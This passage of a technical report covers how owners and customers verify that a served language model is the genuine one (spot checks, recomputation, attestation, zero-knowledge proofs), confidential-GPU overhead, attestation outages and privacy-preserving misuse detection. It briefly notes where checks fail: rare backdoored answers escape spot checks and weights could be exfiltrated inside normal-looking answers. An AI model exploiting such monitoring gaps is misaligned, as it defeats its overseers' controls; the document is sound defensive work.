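*Maverick* (2026) describes a check that lets the client delete the weights after a one-time preparation. Suppose a small layer has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The client multiplies the rows by two secret numbers, 2 and 5, and stores their sum, (17, 24). Later, the server reports that the input (1, 1) produces 3 and 7. The client calculates 2 × 3 + 5 × 7 = 41 from the server's results and 17 × 1 + 24 × 1 = 41 from the stored row. If the server had reported 3 and 8, the client would have got 46 from the results and detected the error. The server does no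 extra calculation, but it has to send intermediate results to the client. Whoever does the preparation needs the weights, so the method suits public models better than secret ones.

### How many answers to check

The expected number of detections is:

answers served × share checked × share altered

If a provider alters 5% of answers and the owner recomputes 1% of all answers, the owner can expect to detect one altered answer in every 2,000 answers (2,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1). This assumes that the owner recognises every altered answer it checks. If it recognises only 80% of them, it can expect one detection in every 2,500 answers.

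If 5% of answers are altered and the owner checks 20 out of 2,000, the owner will find one altered answer on average, but there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 are genuine. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered answer, the owner has to check about 60, which means waiting for about 6,000 answers if 1% are checked.

Spot checks are good at catching providers that cut costs, because a provider has to alter many answers to save much money. Like test prompts, they are poor at catching a backdoor. If a backdoor affects one answer in a million and the owner checks 1% of answers, the owner can expect to detect it once in every 100 million answers. For the most sensitive uses, the owner would do better to recompute every answer.

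When alterations are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose a check wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000, and the owner checks 10,000 answers. If 5% are altered, the check flags those 500 and about 10 honest answers. If none are altered, it still flags about 10, all of them honest. The owner should therefore repeat a failed check on another machine before accusing anyone.

The provider must also hand over its records before it learns which answers the owner will check. Otherwise it could run the genuine model only for those answers. The selection must also come from outside the provider. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that checks a few randomly selected parts of a model's calculation. A provider that generates the selection itself can search for a favourable one in 12.5 milliseconds, according to Song.

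### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that an answer came from particular weights while keeping the weights secret. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the weights, so that it can't switch to different weights later. It then expresses the model's calculation as equations that hold only if every step is correct. An encoding spreads any error widely, so the customer's software can detect it by checking a few random places. Random masking keeps those places from revealing anything about the weights. The customer has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the provider or its hardware.

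These proofs used to be far too slow. *DiFR* cites a system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. The largest model whose output had been proved by November 2026 appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. This was done with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A proof is about 19 megabytes, and a customer needs about 17 seconds to check it on 24 processor threads.

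The figure of 110 tokens per second includes text the model has already read. Solberg explains that each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but by default checks only the one token that follows it. Each checked token therefore takes about nine seconds of GPU time when FlashProve handles 24 windows together. A proof made on its own takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick*. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard, and it doesn't detect an answer that the provider cut short.

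Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole answer, including the random choices and the stopping point. With Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, it took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or about 0.02 seconds per token, and cost 6.4 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable is suitable for public models but not for the one-terabyte model.

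| System | Model | Proving time | What one proof checks | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds in a batch, 58.8 alone | By default, one token after a 1,024-token window | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds | A whole sequence of 4,096 tokens | No |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds | 5 of 163 blocks of the calculation | No |

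All three prove an integer version of the model, because exact equations do not suit floating-point rounding. Sable's integer model picks the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at only 86.3% of positions in one test. FlashProve's differs at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Unless a provider serves the integer version, the proof will therefore be about a slightly different model from the one its customers use.

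Song proposes proving random samples of the ordinary floating-point calculation, within a tolerance. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass. A stricter threshold requires many more samples. Proving a complete answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 570 seconds, roughly 100 times as long as generating it.

FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Proving just 1% of its work would increase a provider's computing by about 72% to 94%. Proof-checking software has checked the proofs of FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match.

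### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the checker needs | What it catches | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Reference answers from a trusted source | A different model in a large enough share of answers | 5.6% for LINEUP; more for some tests if the provider adds instructions | Often hundreds of requests |
| Recomputation | The weights and the conversation | Smaller or compressed models and changed prompts; also wrong token choices if both sides share the random numbers | None in *TOPLOC*'s tests | One reading pass for each answer checked |
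| Attestation | Approved measurements and trust in the chipmaker | Unapproved software and, if the software checks them, altered weights | Possible after a legitimate update | Confidential hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The provider's commitment and the proof | Departures from the committed model in the tokens covered | Practically none if the provider serves the integer version | About 72 to 94 times the ordinary computing for FlashProve |

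### Which method suits which dispute

A customer who suspects a reseller of substituting a cheaper model should start with a statistical test that compares the reseller's responses with those from the official service. The prompts should resemble the customer's normal work, and the customer should repeat the test before complaining. If the results still suggest a substitution, buying directly from the developer may be simpler than proving it.

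An owner whose model runs at a third-party provider should write into the contract that answers will be checked by recomputing them. The provider would use agreed random numbers and send a record with every answer, and the owner would choose 1% of the answers to check. For the one-terabyte model, this requires a trusted server that has its own copy of the weights and the same protection as the main server.

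A customer who distrusts the model's owner can't check answers by recomputing them, because the owner won't share the weights. Attestation is the practical choice if the customer trusts the chipmaker and the answer comes through an encrypted connection to the attested machine. An outside evaluator can use attestation in the same way to confirm that the model it tested is the one in service. The customer could also ask for zero-knowledge proofs of the few answers that justify the expense, such as those behind a large financial decision.

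If customers complain that answers have got worse, the owner needs a different check, because the right model may be running on faulty software. The owner should compare answers to the same prompts on different types of hardware and test quality continuously on the live service, as Anthropic decided to do after its three faults. Customers can keep examples of bad answers with the date and time, so that engineers can match the times against recent changes.

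## The cost in speed, reliability and ease of use

In published tests, confidential computing reduced throughput, the amount of work a server completes per second, by about 1% in some cases and by more than a third in others. Most of the difference comes from the serving software and the workload, both of which an owner can often change. Protection also makes a service harder to run, because staff have to approve updates, keep the key service available and find faults without seeing the data.

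### Why the benchmarks disagree

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one H100 GPU. Confidential mode lowered throughput by 4% to 8%, and the loss tended to shrink with larger batches and longer inputs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, also used one H100 but reported gaps of 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another.

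Part of this disagreement comes from how the slowdown is calculated. On Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues measured 1,459 tokens per second without protection and 1,239 with it. They divided the difference by the protected speed, which gives 17.7%. Dividing by the unprotected speed instead gives a loss of 15.0%, and reduces their 21.1% figure to 17.5%.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* attributes the rest of the slowdown to overhead on each command that the CPU sends to the GPU and on data that GPUs send each other. The study comes from Confidential AI, whose business benefits from low slowdown figures, but it compares the same machine with protection on and off and includes its worst results.

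The CPU starts each piece of GPU work by sending a command. Sending one took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. With eight conversations in a batch, vLLM sent about 185 commands for each decoding step of a nine-billion-parameter model. At about 12 extra microseconds per command, this added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, so throughput fell by a third. A larger batch makes each step longer without adding many commands. If a step normally took 20 milliseconds, the same delay would lower throughput by only about 10%.

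Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a series of commands as a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays after a single command. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

Copying each new token back to the CPU can cause another delay. Serving software normally copies the token while the GPU starts its next step, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait. The wait lowered throughput by 34% to 39% in an unmodified version of SGLang, another open-source serving program. After Confidential AI moved the copying to a separate worker and applied related fixes, throughput for a different model fell by less than 1% in most tests and by 6.5% in the worst.

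Schambach and colleagues reported overheads of 35% to 63% on an H200, with the largest at small batch sizes. They also reported 35% to 74% more time between tokens, which would reduce throughput by roughly 26% to 43%. Because these losses are smaller than the reported overheads, Schambach and colleagues may have calculated overhead as a percentage of the protected speed, as Wang and colleagues did.

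Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows a model only when it uses several of them. Encryption lowered the speed of Blackwell's NVLink connections by 10% to 18%, and small transfers took about four times as long. Larger batches don't remove this slowdown because they also send more data. Hopper GPUs leave NVLink traffic unencrypted, so tests on them don't include it.

On a 229-billion-parameter model, Confidential AI measured a loss of about 3% with each layer split across eight B200 GPUs and 1.5% with four. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. The loss fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt.

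The one-terabyte model needs all eight GPUs, but its owner can choose how to divide it. Splitting every layer across the GPUs makes them exchange results at each one. Many large models contain groups of weights called experts, and the owner can put whole experts on different GPUs. In tests with 256-token answers, a model with split attention layers lost 9% of its speed on 4,000-token prompts and 14.5% on 32,000-token prompts. A different model, whose attention layers were not split, lost 11% on the shorter prompts and 2% on the longer ones.

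Loading weights is much slower in confidential mode. One test on B200s measured 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 normally. At those speeds, loading 125 gigabytes onto each of eight GPUs at once takes about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay hardly matters for a service that runs for months, but it matters a great deal for a server that keeps switching models. When Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) swapped three models in and out of one H100 for *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection. Once a model had loaded, it processed requests equally fast in both modes.

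NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own B300 results range from 92.5% to 99%. The losses in this table are shares of unprotected throughput, except for Schambach and colleagues' figures, whose basis is unclear.

| Test | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B; various batch and input sizes | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B at 10 requests per second; Qwen3-30B-A3B at 5 | 15.0%; 17.5% |
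| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B; batches of 1 to 64 | 35% to 63%, as reported |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, constantly swapped | 31% to 41% |
| Confidential AI, unmodified software | One B200 | Qwen3-8B; 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34% to 39% |
| Confidential AI, tuned software | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7; 32 simultaneous requests, long answers | 1.5%; about 3% |
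| NVIDIA, tuned software | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B; 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0% to 7.5% |

### How many more GPUs to buy

If protection lowers throughput by a fraction s, a load that needs N unprotected GPUs needs:

N ÷ (1 − s)

A load that needs 100 unprotected GPUs therefore needs 103 at a 2% loss and 154 at a 35% loss, rounding up. In eight-GPU servers, that is 13 servers at the lower loss and 20 at the higher. The unprotected service would also need 13, so a well-tuned system may need no extra servers, and tuning the software first could save the owner seven servers.

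The formula works only if s is a share of the unprotected speed. If a study gives the gap as a share of the protected speed, the owner needs N times one plus the gap. Wang and colleagues give their 17.7% gap this way, so the owner needs 118 GPUs.

A test under light load can also understate the cost of protection. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the unprotected Qwen3 model's throughput kept rising up to 40 simultaneous requests, while the protected model's stopped rising at 32. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without it. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15% to 25% extra capacity on similar single-GPU systems. The owner of the one-terabyte model should instead test its own eight-GPU server at the busiest load it expects.

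Confidential mode also reserves 700 megabytes of memory on each B200. That is 5.6 gigabytes across eight GPUs, or about 1.3% of the memory left after loading the one-terabyte model.

### When a security check stops the service

Attestation takes little time. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds with all the services on one machine. The greater risk is that a check fails when the owner needs to restart a server, perhaps after a power cut or an urgent security update.

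Updating any measured component requires a new approval. Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the platform operator may replace a broken virtual machine in an emergency. But if the replacement has different measurements, the key service withholds the key until somebody reviews, approves and registers the new measurements.

The machine can also change without the owner's involvement. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that firmware updates to AMD's security processor can happen at any time. If the owner's policy accepts only one exact version, such an update could block a restart. A policy that sets a minimum version avoids this problem.

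Certificates can expire, and manufacturers can revoke them. If NVIDIA revokes a driver's certificate, the owner has to switch to another driver version, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. Two Microsoft certificates for secure startup expire in June and October 2026, according to Google Cloud. Installing a replacement certificate may change a machine's measurements, so the owner needs to plan well before the old one expires.

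Some checks depend on other companies' services. For example, Intel's verification service sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns an error, and a long delay can make the original request expire. In 2025, NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require an account key from 15 August. If an owner missed the notice, a server that had worked for months could have failed to restart.

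Phala, a confidential-computing company, describes an outage in which a network failure left the program that produces attestation reports unable to reach its certificate server. Attestation then failed for every confidential virtual machine on the host, and no new ones could start. Phala was slow to notice because it had no automatic alert for the program stopping or losing its connection.

Software bugs can have the same effect. Google Cloud warns that GPU attestation may fail because of a mismatched measurement. Restarting from inside the virtual machine doesn't help, so the owner has to stop the machine completely and start it again.

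NVIDIA's driver normally shuts down when no program is using the GPU. In confidential mode, this destroys the session keys, and the GPU must reset and wipe its memory before it can create new ones. In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) therefore tells operators to turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver running.

Losing the decryption key is worse than any of these outages, because every copy of the weights encrypted with that key becomes unusable. If the owner has no other copy, it has to train the model again.

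### Refusing to start or starting unprotected

When a check fails, a server can either refuse to start or start without protection. Refusing may cause an outage, but starting unprotected gives a dishonest platform operator an easy way to steal the weights. The operator controls the network, so it could deliberately block the attestation service and wait for the server to load the weights into ordinary memory. Theft is permanent, unlike an outage, so the server should refuse to start, as NVIDIA also requires in its acceptance tests.

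The owner can reduce the disruption by running a spare server that has already passed attestation. This doubles the cost of a one-server service but adds only about 8% to the cost of one with 13 servers. The owner can also switch customers temporarily to a less valuable model on ordinary machines. That keeps the main model's weights safe but exposes customers' text to the operator, so the owner needs the customers' consent in advance.

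A server that is already running can usually keep working through an outage of the key service, unless it has to renew its permission regularly, as the Weight Custody Manifest requires. If each permission lasts an hour, an outage longer than that stops every server. Longer permissions make the service more reliable but leave the key on a compromised machine for longer.

### Procedures for staying available

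1. Approve updates in stages. The owner adds the new measurements to the policy while the old ones remain valid, updates one server, and watches it before updating the rest. It then removes the old measurements by a fixed date. If the update fixes a security flaw, that date should be within days.

2. Run the key service at two sites. Suppose a restart depends on a certificate service, a revocation service, a verifier and a key service, each available 99.9% of the time. The chance that all four work is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, so one restart in 250 fails at the first attempt. A second, independent key service improves this to about one in 330. Keeping recent certificates and revocation data on site removes much of the remaining risk, but the owner must limit how old the data can be. Both key services need the same policy and the same controls on who can change it.

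3. Keep a backup of the key. The owner can divide it into five parts so that any three can restore it, and give each part to a different employee. Losing two parts then does no permanent harm, and two dishonest employees cannot restore the key by themselves. The owner should also keep an offline copy of the weights under a different key, although that is one more copy to guard.

4. Test attestation continuously. A small test machine can request a harmless key every few minutes and alert staff if the request fails. This would reveal an outage like Phala's before a server needed to restart. A separate calendar should track certificate expiry dates and changes to suppliers' services.

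5. Rehearse recovery. NVIDIA's list of failures includes host reboots, GPU resets, unexpected firmware changes, expired certificates and key service outages. Staff should practise each one, then restart the whole service from nothing and time it. They should also restore the key from its backup while the people who normally do this are away.

### Finding faults without seeing the data

Confidential mode restricts many of the tools that engineers use to investigate a slow or broken model.

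| Task | Limit | What staff can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling GPU programs | NVIDIA's detailed GPU tracing doesn't work | Time whole requests, or use a test machine with a public model |
| Timing short operations | The usual timers are inaccurate and can even give negative times | Use the GPU's global timer |
| Reading crash reports | Memory dumps can contain weights, keys and customers' text | Record only error codes and the names of the functions involved |
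| Moving a running virtual machine to another server | NVIDIA doesn't support this for directly attached GPUs | Start a second server, redirect customers, then stop the first |
| Sharing a GPU | Hardware partitions (MIG) were unsupported in late 2025 | Use a whole GPU |
| Logging | Customers' text stays out of logs by default | Record response times, errors and software versions |

According to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*, the limit on moving virtual machines comes from attaching a GPU directly, so it affects ordinary virtual machines too. The lack of hardware partitions is a particular problem for small models, because the owner of a 10-gigabyte model has to choose between confidential mode and a cheaper share of a GPU.

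Network cards also cannot read directly from GPU memory in confidential mode, so data for another server has to pass through the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite speeds of 3 gigabytes per second for this route, compared with 40 for a direct transfer without protection. In the running example, the KV cache for a 10,000-token conversation is about 2.6 gigabytes, so moving it to another server would take about 0.9 seconds instead of 0.07. The one-terabyte model avoids this delay as long as it runs on one server.

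These limits can make a fault hard to identify. In one of Confidential AI's early tests, confidential mode appeared to slow a model by 16%, but the true figure was 2%. Earlier programs had left the GPU in a faulty state, which made it look fully busy while it did less work. Restarting the system fixed the problem. Privacy rules can slow diagnosis further, as they did with three faults at Anthropic in 2025.

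A machine with debugging turned on should not receive the key, so engineers should try to reproduce the fault on a separate machine with invented prompts and a public model of similar design. If the fault appears only with the real weights, the test machine needs the same protection as the live server.

Attackers can also use crash reports to steal sensitive data, so the approved software should remove that data before a report leaves the virtual machine. Short reports are also faster to send. With outgoing traffic limited to 1 megabit per second, a one-gigabyte memory dump would take more than two hours.

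### Hiding prompts while detecting misuse

NVIDIA advises operators to collect enough information to keep the service available, but not enough to reconstruct customers' text. Operators can use that information to detect a crash or a sudden rise in traffic, but not to tell that a customer is asking for help with a cyberattack.

The owner can run a misuse detector inside the protected virtual machine and let it send out only an account number and a warning category. This keeps the text hidden from the platform operator, but the detector needs computing capacity and becomes part of the software that the owner must approve. New kinds of misuse may require frequent updates, each of which needs new measurements. The small trusted loader described earlier avoids some of these approvals, but only for software that doesn't handle decrypted text.

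A warning is hard to check without the text of the conversation that triggered it. If a service handles one million requests a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff receive 1,000 false warnings daily. They can't dismiss these without more information, and blocking every flagged account would punish honest customers. The owner therefore has to decide which warnings justify showing the conversation to a reviewer, and tell customers about these reviews before they sign up.

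A detector that sees one conversation at a time would also miss distillation, which Anthropic noticed by comparing many accounts. The owner could compare accounts inside protected memory, but this means keeping customers' text, or data derived from it, for longer, which conflicts with a promise of zero data retention. At an air-gapped site, warnings cannot reach the owner unless somebody carries them out, so the owner depends largely on the customer to report its own misuse.

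### What each protection costs

| Protection | Speed or capacity | Uptime | Staff effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole server for one owner | Idle capacity in quiet hours | No crashes caused by other tenants | Low |
| Confidential computing | Roughly 1% to 8% in the better results; a third or more with unsuitable software | Needs a planned switch between servers for maintenance | High; fewer debugging tools |
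| Attestation and key release | About a second per start | A failed check can block a restart | High; staff approve each measured update |
| Separate customer caches | Mean wait 39% longer in the earlier example | Little effect | Low |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | None below the limit | Customers may have to wait during sudden peaks | Moderate; staff investigate alarms |
| Error-correcting memory | 3% to 10% slower on an A6000 | The GPU needs a reset after an error it can't correct | Low |
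| Checksums and test prompts | Roughly 0.2% together | A failed check takes a server out of service | Low |
| Padding to hide the size of answers | More traffic and less smooth answers | Little effect | Low |
| Recomputing 1% of answers | A second trusted server | Little effect | Moderate; staff guard another copy of the weights |

An owner that runs its own service and has to cut costs should stop recomputing answers before it drops any other safeguard. This frees a whole eight-GPU server in the running example and removes a copy of the weights that a thief could target. Attestation, checksums and test prompts would still detect many of the same problems, but rare wrong answers could go unnoticed for longer, and so could a thief who hides weights inside normal-looking answers. An owner whose model runs at a third-party provider should keep recomputing, because it may have no other good way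 to check what the provider is running.
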